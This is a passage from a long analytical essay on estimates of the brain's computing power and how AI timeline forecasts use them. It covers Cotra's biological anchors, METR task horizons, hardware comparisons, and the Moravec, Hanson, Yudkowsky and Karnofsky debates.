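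David Schneider-Joseph raised a different objection, reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged how far AI algorithms lagged behind the brain by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He argued that these comparisons have almost nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same gap twenty years earlier or later, even though algorithms improve enormously over such a period.

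If he is right, the model offered no good way to estimate the starting point from which it measured progress. Because the brain figure and the adjustment to it enter the formula twice, each order of magnitude of error in the adjustment shifts the training requirement by nearly two orders of magnitude. That is about five years of growth at Cotra's rates, but less than two at the measured rates.

### Whether the anchors cancelled out

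Alexander partly defends the anchors by arguing that the highest and lowest ones cancel, leaving the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days, near the average. He concludes that Cotra's estimates would barely have changed if she had used only that anchor. This is true of the median, because the weights are symmetrical, but not of the spread. The evolution anchor and the "none of these" category together hold 20% of the probability, and without them much less probability would fall after 2100.

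A critic who replied to his essay rejects this defence. Averaging helps when several methods estimate the same quantity with independent errors, or when someone is choosing between a few well-understood possibilities. The critic argues that neither applies to the anchors. Nematodes account for most of the computation in the evolution anchor, and how much they compute has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. The critic sees the use of such a number as a sign that the method was no longer grounded in reality, and therefore distrusts the more sensible-looking anchors too.

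I think the reply is right that a reasonable average doesn't show that the estimates behind it are sound. But the medium-horizon anchor depends on the brain figure, the scaling of data and a guess about the horizon, not on the nematodes, and each of those three inputs needs its own test.

The same critic disputes Alexander's claim that progress has been smooth. Around 2024, developers began to improve results by letting models compute for longer before answering. The critic sees this as the kind of new method that Cotra's model could not capture, while Alexander considers it too small a change to count. Another commenter agrees with Alexander, saying that longer computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

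Alexander also thinks existing AI systems have ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because they can do most tasks that take people seconds but aren't human-level AI. This confuses the time a task takes a person with Cotra's horizon, which is the length of experience behind each training example. She thought that skills learned over short horizons might transfer to longer tasks. The anchor also calls for more compute than anyone has used. Even at 10.7-fold annual growth, effective compute would have risen from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to about 10^29 in 2026, several hundred times less than the anchor's 10^32.

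### Whether the wide error bar did less harm

The forecast suggests that a wide, visible error bar does less harm than a narrow one that nobody examines. Switching from the medium-horizon anchor to the short or long one changes the requirement by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or six years at Cotra's growth rates. Her error on algorithms amounted to 14 years. Readers could see the uncertainty about the anchors in every chart of the results, but they had little warning about the algorithms unless they read her notes on them.

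The comparison supports the lesson, with two reservations. First, the full spread of the anchors, from lifetime to evolution, is fourteen orders of magnitude, which amounts to 36 years at a constant 0.39 orders a year, far more than six. Second, nobody will know how wrong the requirement was until somebody trains a transformative model. If Crox's lower figure is closer to the truth, the visible error was large as well.

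A wide range can also give false reassurance. Cotra's dates ran from 2031 to beyond 2100, but nearly all of that width came from uncertainty about the requirement, so it didn't protect the forecast against an error in growth. Using the measured growth rates with her weights unchanged moves the halfway point to about 2031, the year by which she had put the chance at 10%. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander reports for 2026.

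The forecast's harm also depends on how people used it. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, called it the forecast he found most informative. Eliezer Yudkowsky charges that the organisation let a median thirty years away determine its funding, and that conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 did not excuse this. If he is right, stating the error bar helped little, because decision-makers acted on the median.

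The commenter who defended Open Philanthropy agreed that its median timeline in 2020 was roughly thirty years, but doubted that this much affected its grants for technical research, because people who fund or do such research tend to plan for short timelines anyway, since those are the cases they can most easily influence. If so, Open Philanthropy acted on the early end of the range, as a wide error bar should encourage. Neither side produced grant records to settle the matter.

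### What forecasters use instead

Current forecasts mostly extrapolate from what AI systems can do. The best-known measure is the task horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. A forecaster extends the trend in this horizon until it reaches a length that seems sufficient for some important ability. The AI Futures team, for example, guessed that AI would start to improve itself in earnest at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months.

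This forecast also depends on when two lines cross, but it uses a required horizon in place of the brain's computing power. Its advantage is that researchers can measure the rising line directly, without converting algorithms into an equivalent amount of compute. But they can run out of tasks long enough to measure it reliably. When Alexander wrote in February 2026, systems were approaching a horizon of one day. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

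The target is still a guess, but a wrong guess shifts the forecast by fewer years. Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about seven months over 2019–2025. A month-long horizon is ten months away at the faster rate and two years away at the slower one. Tripling the required horizon would add five to eleven months. Alexander cautions that the horizon needed for real work may correspond to a very different number on METR's chart, since test tasks only roughly represent actual jobs.

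Other forecasters estimate how much AI speeds up AI research. Davidson's model estimates this from the share of tasks that AI can automate, and Crox's version extrapolates a requirement from existing systems instead of setting it in advance. If AI did some research tasks instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, automating 20% of the work would make research 1.25 times as fast, automating 50% would make it twice as fast, and automating 90% would make it ten times as fast.

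Most of the acceleration therefore comes near the end and depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate. An error of ten percentage points in the automated share changes the speed-up from 1.25 to 1.43 at 20%, but from five to ten at 80%. Researchers may respond to cheap AI labour by doing far more of the automated tasks, which would raise the speed-up above these figures.

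## How hardware claims and later papers quote the range

Forecasters may have moved on to task horizons, but other writers still use estimates of the brain's computing power. Some compare an estimate with the speed of a new machine to show that hardware has caught up with the brain. Others divide by it to work out what an artificial worker would cost per hour, or how many artificial minds the world's chips could run. Both calculations are easiest with a single number, so writers often leave out the error bar.

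### Machines that have passed an estimate

In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom was careful to say only that the supercomputer Blue Gene/L had exceeded Moravec's estimate for the brain. Its 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second were about 1/400 of Bostrom's own upper estimate of 10^17, and 1/77,000 of the 2 × 10^19 he calculated in the same postscript.

A machine's speed can be as ambiguous as the brain's. Moravec (1998), in *Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3*, rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for processing chess moves but at 1,000 MIPS for general-purpose work. He put people's general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second. The earliest electronic computers did a few thousand calculations per second, according to his *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), so by that measure they were already faster than people.

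### What a chip of 2026 can match

An AI chip's speed also depends on precision, the number of bits that store each number. Fewer bits allow more operations per second, but each operation is less exact. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) lists peak speeds for Nvidia's B200 chip of 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, 4.5 × 10^15 with 16-bit numbers and 1.8 × 10^16 with 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit speed is 450 times the 64-bit speed. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers for Nvidia's newer Rubin chip.

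The table shows roughly how many chips it would take to reach each estimate at these peak speeds.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | B200, 64-bit | B200, 16-bit | Rubin, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 500 | 5 | 1 |
| Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10^17 | 2,500 | 23 | 2 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10^18 | 25,000 | 220 | 20 |
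| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10^22 | 250 million | 2.2 million | 200,000 |

Whether a single chip exceeds Moravec's estimate therefore depends on the precision. Carlsmith assumes 8-bit synapses, so the low-precision columns are a fair comparison for his figures, but a simulation of ion channels may need more bits.

xAI's Colossus supercomputer has a theoretical low-precision speed of over 10^20 FLOP/s. This exceeds the spiking-network estimate and Bostrom's estimate of 2 × 10^19, but is about a hundredth of the electrophysiology estimate.

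Peak speeds overstate how much useful work the hardware can do. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the best case for Nvidia's older H100 at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, but thought 10^15 FLOP/s was an optimistic average for useful work. Memory is a tighter limit than speed, as it was for the V100. It would take 1,250 H100s to hold the 10^14 bytes that Moravec estimated for the brain.

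In May 2023 the lowest cloud price for an H100 was $4.76 an hour. If performance per dollar has since grown 1.49-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips, the same computing power would cost about $1.20 an hour in late 2026. If that price buys 10^15 useful FLOP/s, 10^17 would cost $120 an hour and 10^22 would cost $12 million an hour.

The higher estimates look even harder to reach when power consumption is included. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, performs 5.9 × 10^10 64-bit operations per joule. At that efficiency, 10^15 FLOP/s would take 17 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts, and 10^22 FLOP/s would take 170 gigawatts, more than three times the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2024.

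### Counting messages instead of operations

AI Impacts tried to avoid choosing an operation by measuring communication instead. It used traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a test in which a computer builds a graph, a network of points joined by edges, and then searches it. The score is the number of edges the computer follows per second. Grace (2015) argued in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* that communication slows large computers and may also limit the brain, which devotes much of its resources to communication.

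The test can't be run on a brain, so Grace estimated a score by treating the brain as a graph of neurons and counting each pulse crossing a synapse as one traversed edge. She multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 pulses per second to get 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). Sequoia, the supercomputer that held the record in 2015, scored 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, which is slightly above her low estimate for the brain and about a thirtieth of her high one.

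The method shares the main uncertainties of synapse counts because it uses the same two inputs. It uses the firing rate of neurons as a proxy for how often synapses carry signals, which researchers had found too hard to measure. It avoids having to decide how many FLOP a pulse is worth, the factor with the widest range in Carlsmith's estimate, but anyone who converts TEPS to FLOP/s still has to decide this.

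At 2015 prices, matching the brain's TEPS would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. Grace assumed that the price would fall tenfold every four years, which she called a "fairly wild guess". At that rate, it would reach $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, between 2022 and 2029. If the price instead fell tenfold every 5.8 years, as Epoch AI's rate for AI chips implies, it would reach $100 an hour between about 2025 and 2034.

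A direct check would require current prices per TEPS. The nearest substitute is the range of 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s that AI Impacts derived from the estimate. At May 2023 rental prices and 10^15 useful FLOP/s per H100, that much computing power cost between $43 and $1,600 an hour. The low end already met Grace's target, and the high end would meet it around 2030 at Epoch AI's rate.

This agrees well with her forecast only at low precision. AI Impacts based its conversion on supercomputers, whose speeds usually refer to 64-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs only 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s at that precision, which raises the 2023 cost to between $710 and $27,000 an hour, so even the low end misses the target. Chip makers have concentrated on low-precision arithmetic since 2015, and there is no reason to assume the old ratio between communication and arithmetic still holds.

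### How 10^15 to 10^21 became a 16% chance

Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, wrote their essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. They put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, at 0.4%. They get this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps. One step, which they give a 16% chance, is that running such a system costs less than $25 an hour for each human worker it equals.

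They start by describing Carlsmith's four methods as converging on 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Those numbers are the thresholds in his headline conclusion, not the ends of a range his methods produced. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, so a range that starts there leaves out more than half of his probability.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then argue that the brain is near the top of this range, at 10^20 to 10^21. They add three orders of magnitude because a real neuron is far more complex than an artificial one, and two more because a neuron has to compute whether to fire, perhaps 100 times a second, even when it stays silent. The second reason is a fair objection to counting only pulses. The first relies on the large network from Beniaguev's team, which gives only an upper bound. That network imitated a simulated cell, not, as the essay says, laboratory recordings.

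They also call it "an astonishing claim" that a brain might perform no more computation than one H100. It may be astonishing, but that is weak evidence against it, because nobody has a reliable intuition about how much computation a brain performs.

To go from the brain's computing power to what AGI would need, they spread their probability evenly over ten bins, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 or more. In their cost table, a system in the 10^16 bin becomes cheap enough if computing gets 10 times cheaper than in 2023, which they think is 98% likely. The 10^17 bin requires computing to get 100 times cheaper (48%), the 10^18 bin 1,000 times (8%) and the 10^19 bin 10,000 times (2%). Weighting each of these probabilities by 10% and adding them gives a 16% chance that AGI becomes cheap enough.

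The next table repeats the calculation with other distributions, splitting Carlsmith's wider bands evenly on a logarithmic scale.

| FLOP/s that AGI needs | Chance of costing under $25 an hour | Chance of transformative AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| Their ten equal bins | 16% | 0.4% |
| Even spread from 10^15 to 10^21 | 26% | 0.6% |
| Carlsmith's credences | 66% | 1.7% |
| Carlsmith's credences, with enough chips and power certain | 66% | 3.6% |

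The last row is included because lower computing requirements would also make it easier to build enough chips and power stations, a step the essay puts at 46%. Restoring Carlsmith's range makes the cost step four times as likely and contradicts the essay's title. But the total stays below 4% because the other steps also reduce it, so someone who thinks 0.4% is far too pessimistic has to dispute some of those steps as well as the brain figure.

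His credences also apply to a particular kind of brain model, and the first AGI may be less efficient than such a model. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that engineers rarely match the efficiency of evolved systems quickly, and nobody has yet copied muscles or photosynthesis well. This is a reason to keep some of their upper bins.

Their argument about energy depends more heavily on the brain figure. They calculate that a system running at 10^21 FLOP/s would need a million H100s and about a gigawatt of power. A hundred million such systems would use 10^17 watts, about as much as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable. At 10^15 FLOP/s, each system would need one H100 and about 1.4 kilowatts. A hundred million of them would use 140 gigawatts, which is three times what all data centres used in 2024 but would not threaten the planet.

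### A requirement that users can change

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, treats the computing requirement as a setting. In the model, investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The link between computing power and automation draws on Moravec's 1976 essay and Cotra's forecast. More compute for training and running AI widens the range of tasks machines can do, and more compute for running it also increases the number of "digital workers" available for each automated task.

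Users can see the effect of an error bar by changing the requirement for full automation and running the model again. If each digital worker needed a hundred times as much computing power, the same chips would run a hundredth as many workers. That shortfall could then grow, because fewer workers would produce less output to reinvest.

The standard version assumes that investors know the requirement in advance. An optional extension lets them be unsure and revise their beliefs as results come in. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to discourage investment and slow automation. In that version, investors' doubts can move the central forecast, in addition to the spread of possible dates around it that the error bar shows.

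### How many digital minds

Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates how many "digital minds" there could be by 2050. He uses the term for AI systems with traits such as stable goals, personality and intelligence, which make them natural candidates for moral consideration. One of his two methods multiplies the world's AI computing power by the share that might go to digital minds, then divides by the FLOP/s each one needs.

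Shiller uses 10^15 FLOP/s for a human-sized mind and describes this as Carlsmith's preferred estimate. His other benchmarks are all lower. They are 10^13 or 10^14 for only the parts of the brain that matter for a mind, 10^12 for a mouse brain, and 8 × 10^14 and 1.4 × 10^12 for two of Meta's language models. The figure for the larger model seems to be ten times too high, because it is 570 times the figure for the smaller model, while the larger model has only 58 times as many parameters.

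Shiller concludes that a shortage of computing power is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds. His other method, which estimates demand, gives a median of 1.34 billion digital minds in 2050, and his moderate scenario for that year has 3.25 × 10^25 FLOP/s of computing power. The share of it needed to run all of them at once depends on the benchmark:

| FLOP/s per mind | Share of the world's AI computing power |
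|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10^12 (small language model) | 0.006% |
| 10^13 | 0.04% |
| 10^15 | 4% |
| 10^17 | 410% |

Shiller thinks digital minds will most plausibly get between 0.001% and 0.1% of total computing power. His conclusion holds for the small language model and for the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. At 10^15, it requires a larger share than he considers most plausible, unless most of the minds are idle at any given time, as virtual friends and assistants would be. At 10^17, there wouldn't be enough computing power even if all of it went to digital minds. Shiller prefers language models to brains as a guide because he doesn't expect future AI systems to copy biology. The omitted upper half of Carlsmith's range therefore weakens his conclusion less than the table might suggest.

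### Brains per civilisation

Sharma asks how much machine thinking a civilisation could power. The paper builds on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they command. A Type I civilisation uses about as much energy as its planet receives from its star. Sharma multiplies a civilisation's power by the share that goes to computing and by 10^12 operations per joule, then divides by 10^16 FLOP/s per human brain to get the equivalent number of brains.

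The paper gives the brain figure an error of at least one order of magnitude either way and states that estimates in the literature range from 10^15 to 10^17, citing Sandberg and Bostrom among others. But Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for the three levels of detail their workshop favoured start at 10^18, above the top of that range.

If humanity spent all its energy on computing, it could run 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or two billion brain-equivalents at 10^16 FLOP/s per brain. With Sharma's error bar, the count ranges from 200 million to 20 billion. With Carlsmith's mechanistic range, it ranges from 200 million to two trillion. Across the full spread of published estimates, from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s per brain, it ranges from 20 trillion brains down to 1/500 of one.

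None of this affects Sharma's main conclusion that today's energy supply could support far more machine computation than anyone uses. That conclusion compares two amounts of computing power, so the brain figure cancels out. The ranking of civilisations is unaffected for the same reason.

Claims about how many minds could be run depend more on the estimate used for one brain. Sharma calculates that a Type I civilisation that spent 1% of its power on computing could run ten billion brain-equivalents, more than one for every person alive today. At 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, the same civilisation could run only one for every eight people.

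Sharma doesn't apply the error bar consistently either. The paper estimates that the world's AI-grade computing in 2024 was between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s, and converts this to 10^5 to 10^7 brain-equivalents. But dividing by 10^15 and 10^17 gives about 2 × 10^4 to 10^7. The logarithmic midpoint is therefore about 440,000, rather than the million that Sharma compares to the population of a major metropolitan area.

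### A hundred million MIPS printed as a hundred

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose making AI safer by limiting it to human abilities, including a cap on its operations per second. They report that Moravec thought it would take "about 100 MIPS" to replicate all human functions, but he wrote "about 100 million MIPS" in the chapter they cite, "Brains, Eyes and Computers". Their figure is too low by a factor of a million and would make the brain no more powerful than a 1997 personal computer.

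In the next sentence they give Bostrom's upper estimate of 10^17 operations per second, a billion times higher, without commenting on the gap. The mistake does little harm because their later discussion of a cap uses only Bostrom's figure.

That choice is a bigger problem than the misprint. A high estimate is the safe choice for someone buying a computer to match the brain, but someone setting a safety limit has to use a low one. If 10^13 were enough, a cap of 10^17 would leave an AI with 10,000 times the computing power it needed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognise part of the problem, warning that the brain's algorithms may not be the best possible, so an AI with better ones could outperform people using the same number of operations.

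## Whether so uncertain a number can support a timeline argument

Authors who use the brain to date human-level AI reach very different conclusions, from Moravec's 2020s to the doubts of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. But they share an argument with four premises:

1. The brain shows that some amount of computation is enough for human-level intelligence.
2. That amount lies within a known range.
3. Affordable hardware will cross the range by certain dates.
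4. Human-level AI will follow soon after the hardware.

The error bar on an estimate of brain-equivalent computing power covers only uncertainty about that figure. Even if researchers learned the exact figure, a timeline argument based on it could still fail because hardware stopped improving or because nobody knew what software to run.

### The brain as proof that some amount is enough

Unless the brain does something that no computer can imitate, a program running at a finite number of operations per second could do the same work, and few authors in this debate dispute that. But this doesn't mean anyone is close to writing such a program. Every brain-equivalent estimate assumes the right software, and nobody can work out that software by examining brain tissue.

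Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, thinks an expert builder could match the brain with fewer operations than the brain uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything people do at the speed of perception can take no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast chip can simulate many slow parts by taking them in turn, but the reverse isn't possible in general. Synapses are also noisy, so exact arithmetic takes more synapses than transistors.

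His third reason is that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. This is weaker evidence, because a brain that wastes energy on every pulse may still need few pulses. Dividing the Landauer limit of 7 × 10^21 bits per second by 500,000 gives 1.4 × 10^16, about the median of the synapse counts, so the inefficiency is compatible with the usual estimates. The commenter jacob_cannell also disputes the premise, arguing that the brain is at the limits of practical conventional computing.

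### How well anyone knows the range

The range is too uncertain to call known. Carlsmith put only 60% of his probability between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, and a more efficient program might need far less computing power than the kind of brain model he considered.

Yudkowsky accepts that neuroscience could still produce surprises. He would not be astonished to learn that chemical changes inside neurons require more computation than Moravec allowed for, but he would be if intelligence required tracking every molecule of neurotransmitter. He attributes his ability to tell plausible surprises from implausible ones to long experience, which other people can't check.

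### Whether the hardware arrives on time

The hardware premise has the best record of the four. In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010. By Moravec's later account, Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2004 by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. He also expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by 2030. At the 2020 price of a V100 chip, $1,000 already bought 10^13 FLOP/s, though that price excludes the rest of the computer.

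Moravec extended the right trend, and it lasted long enough. Human-level AI did not appear in 2004, but he had not said it would. It is harder to say what a date for brain-equivalent hardware implies about AI.

### Hanson and Moravec on what holds AI back

In 1998 Moravec attributed AI's slow progress to its researchers' computers, which still ran at about one MIPS in 1990, as they had in 1960. Hanson asked whether he meant the typical researcher's computer or the best one. If the typical computer limited progress, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If the best one did, Moravec had to show that no AI researcher had used a computer faster than one MIPS, and Hanson thought some had used the Connection Machine, which had thousands of small processors.

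In 1992 Moravec adapted his robot-mapping program to a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors in half a dozen different ways, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, when his desktop computer delivered 20. He also calculated that confiscating the equipment of 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1% would multiply each remaining site's computing power by 100, a gain of about seven years. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that the remaining sites would still come out ahead, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers is ten times as much for each.

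Hanson's other objection was that Moravec's evidence came from the fields most likely to support him. Moravec had shown that progress tracked computer speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. According to Hanson, many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computer speed limited progress there, and had instead chosen problems that seemed limited by knowledge.

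Moravec answered that those researchers had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most intelligence is unconscious and requires trillions of operations per second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge." Hanson asked whether faster computers would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec did not say that they would. He still held that computing power determined the rate of progress under current conditions, but agreed that bigger systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet managed. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for it.

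Moravec thought the work was feasible because evolution had produced natural intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, by his count, and engineers had already repeated much of its progress. His toy model shows how much the timeline depends on such trial and error. In it, 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20. Cutting the staff to 500 and spending the savings on computers brings the date forward to year 19, cutting it to 125 gives year 17, and cutting it to ten gives year 14. Each date assumes that the remaining researchers make every discovery the original 1,000 would have made. Moravec doubted that ten people could, because many contributions depend on luck and a small group has fewer chances to get lucky.

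Hanson pointed out that Moravec's model didn't specify how many trials were needed or how fast people and machines could complete them. The speed matters because, at some point, adding researchers makes each one less productive. Otherwise the best plan would be to stop all research, wait until the hardware became cheap, and then hire millions of people, which nobody believes. So even in Moravec's own model, the crossing date is the date of AI only if enough people have done enough experiments by then.

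Some of Moravec's contemporaries thought the hardware had already arrived. McCarthy, his adviser in the 1970s, joked that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins." In the 1998 discussion, the engineer Dan Clemmensen guessed that less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips would give a desktop computer the power of Deep Blue for other tasks as well as chess. If so, he wrote, human-level AI was "merely" a matter of programming. If either man was right about the hardware, the programming has taken decades even with enough computing power available.

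### What later progress adds

Deep learning has strengthened Moravec's side of the exchange, because researchers found methods that keep improving with more computation. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman argued that hardware deserves the most attention in forecasts because it has changed the most. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour applied to AI has grown by only a few.

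Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that a constant amount of labour can still produce steadily better algorithms. She asked whether the search method of older chess programs could match DeepMind's AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra computation, or whether a chatbot like Eliza, which follows simple scripts, could ever compete with GPT-3.

Chess allows a direct comparison of hardware and software progress, because old programs still run on new computers. Paul Christiano described an experiment that set Fritz, the world computer chess champion of 1995, against the much later program Stockfish 8. A team could have won in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the computation if it had modern software, or for less than a thousandth of the cost if it had modern hardware. Hardware therefore looks much more important for reaching the 1995 level of play. Software looks more important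 for reaching the 2015 level, because the old programs can't make good use of the extra computing power.

Both inputs mattered, and their relative importance depends on the target. This supports a weak version of the fourth premise, that more computing power makes new methods possible, but it doesn't show how long people will take to find the methods needed for human-level AI.

### Yudkowsky's case against the biological figure

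Yudkowsky's 2021 essay is mostly an invented dialogue whose characters include a fictional Moravec, a stand-in for Open Philanthropy, and a confused objector named Humbali. Yudkowsky's own character argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available each year, how much people know about building AI each year, and how much computing power the job takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph only for the computing power available each year.

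Yudkowsky agrees that hardware will eventually be powerful enough for AI, since it improves and the computing power required falls as people learn more. But estimates of the brain's computing power, including those based on the retina, don't show how much is needed now or how fast that amount is falling. A small computer might be enough if people understood well how to build AI, but if they knew very little, they might have to repeat evolution's search, which one estimate puts at 10^43 operations.

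Yudkowsky's best-known argument is an analogy with energy. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use power. He argues that they will differ just as much in how they use computation, and that comparing their operations seems more reasonable only because we know less about that difference. The brain's computing power and the computation that human-level AI will need are both unknown, and measuring both in FLOP/s doesn't make one a good guide to the other.

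If he is right, widening the error bar would not help. His example is a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If someone guesses that it now takes an IQ of 200 and that the smartest person alive has 190, the law gives 15 years. Estimating the 200 by several methods, each with a wide range, would not make the answer informative, because nothing connects the guess to when the world would actually be destroyed. In his view, forecasters kept repairing the brain argument in this way. When the computation needed to run a brain gave poor dates, they turned to the computation needed to evolve one, and then to the computation needed to train a network of the brain's size.

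He also tested Open Philanthropy's assumption that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years. At that rate, algorithms became about 50 times as efficient over the 15 years to 2021, so the methods of 2006 could have reproduced any AI result of 2021 with 50 times the computation. He didn't believe this, because in 2006 researchers could barely train networks with more than a few layers. The chess experiment supports his objection, since some old methods stop improving however much hardware they get.

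Open Philanthropy's character has one good reply, that Yudkowsky can't call the biological figure both irrelevant and predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes the point and separates the two claims. He thinks the figure is very weak evidence about dates, and he thinks for other reasons that Open Philanthropy's dates are too late. He avoids naming a year in the essay, though according to Alexander's earlier post, *Biological Anchors*, he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

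Holden Karnofsky answered the energy argument in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it had shown insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power use, if it were now approaching the brain's level, and if no better measure existed. He thinks computation comes much closer than power use to meeting these conditions.

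Yudkowsky suspected that the design behind GPT-3 would stall not far beyond that model, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found in 2026 that the relation between computation and performance had mostly held. This is a good defence of forecasting AI from computing power. However, the relation was measured in AI systems, and it shows only that more computation helps, not that anything special happens at the brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Insects provide only a loose link between computation in brains and in AI systems, so the brain figure remains a rough guess at how much computation human-level AI needs.

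### What *Mind Children* forecast

The dialogue begins in 1988 with Moravec predicting human-level AI in about 2010. Several readers objected that he had made no such prediction. Christiano quoted the forecast in Moravec's book, which was that the hardware would be available in a $10 million machine before 2010 and in a $1,000 one by 2030, if computers kept improving at the same rate. He took Moravec to expect that AI would transform the world between 2010 and 2030. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed to the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years," which implies 2028.

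The writer gwern had raised an earlier objection based on Moravec's 1998 paper, and Yudkowsky suggested in reply that Moravec might have revised a wrong argument after ten more years had passed. That doesn't explain the passages from 1988. The 2010 date is for the expensive machine, and treating it as the date of AI assumes that AI would arrive as soon as any machine was fast enough, but Moravec thought progress depended on the computers researchers could use.

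The correction removes the essay's first example of a failed forecast, since 2028 and 2030 are still in the future. Karnofsky, defending Moravec, called the 1988 prediction impressive compared with most people's assumption that AI was nowhere near, but he took the predicted dates to be "2010-2020." Moravec's actual dates were later, so his forecast looks even better to anyone who expects human-level AI around 2030. Yudkowsky's argument about the missing graphs doesn't depend on what Moravec predicted.

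### Bounds in place of dates

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) agrees with many of the criticisms of Cotra's forecast. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI through one giant training run of the kind she modelled. He uses her work to judge which probabilities are reasonable, not to find the most likely year.

| Transformative AI by | His probability | Probabilities he could sympathise with | Main support |
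|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% | some plausible training runs become affordable |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | very large runs become affordable, after 40 more years of research |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% | repeating evolution's computation becomes affordable, after 80 more years |

The probabilities for 2060 and 2100 rest on what he calls a soft upper bound. By the time developers can afford one expensive route to transformative AI, somebody will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one. This argument still holds if someone invents a new kind of AI, because people would presumably choose it only if it was easier or cheaper.

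Yudkowsky's critique doesn't undermine the claim that computation will be plentiful by a certain date, provided that hardware and spending keep growing. But for AI to exist by then, the computation-heavy approach must also work. Yudkowsky thinks it probably wouldn't, while Karnofsky thinks something close to it probably would. The estimate of the brain's computing power can't settle this disagreement, because nobody trained the brain that way.

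Data may also run short before computation does. One reader of Karnofsky's reply pointed out that GPT-3 could learn from ordinary text because its task was to predict the next word. Nobody knows what data or simulated environments would teach the hardest human skills. Another reader thought money would solve this. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to build the missing data or environments. The first reader replied that this works for translations and labelled videos, but that these are familiar examples because they are easy.

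Even the computation needed to repeat evolution is only an uncertain upper bound. Simulating every ancestor would be enough only if the simulation included the details that mattered, and nobody knows which ones did. Karnofsky replied that Cotra's evolution anchor, despite its size, still implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. That estimate depends on her assumption that a search as large as evolution's would succeed.

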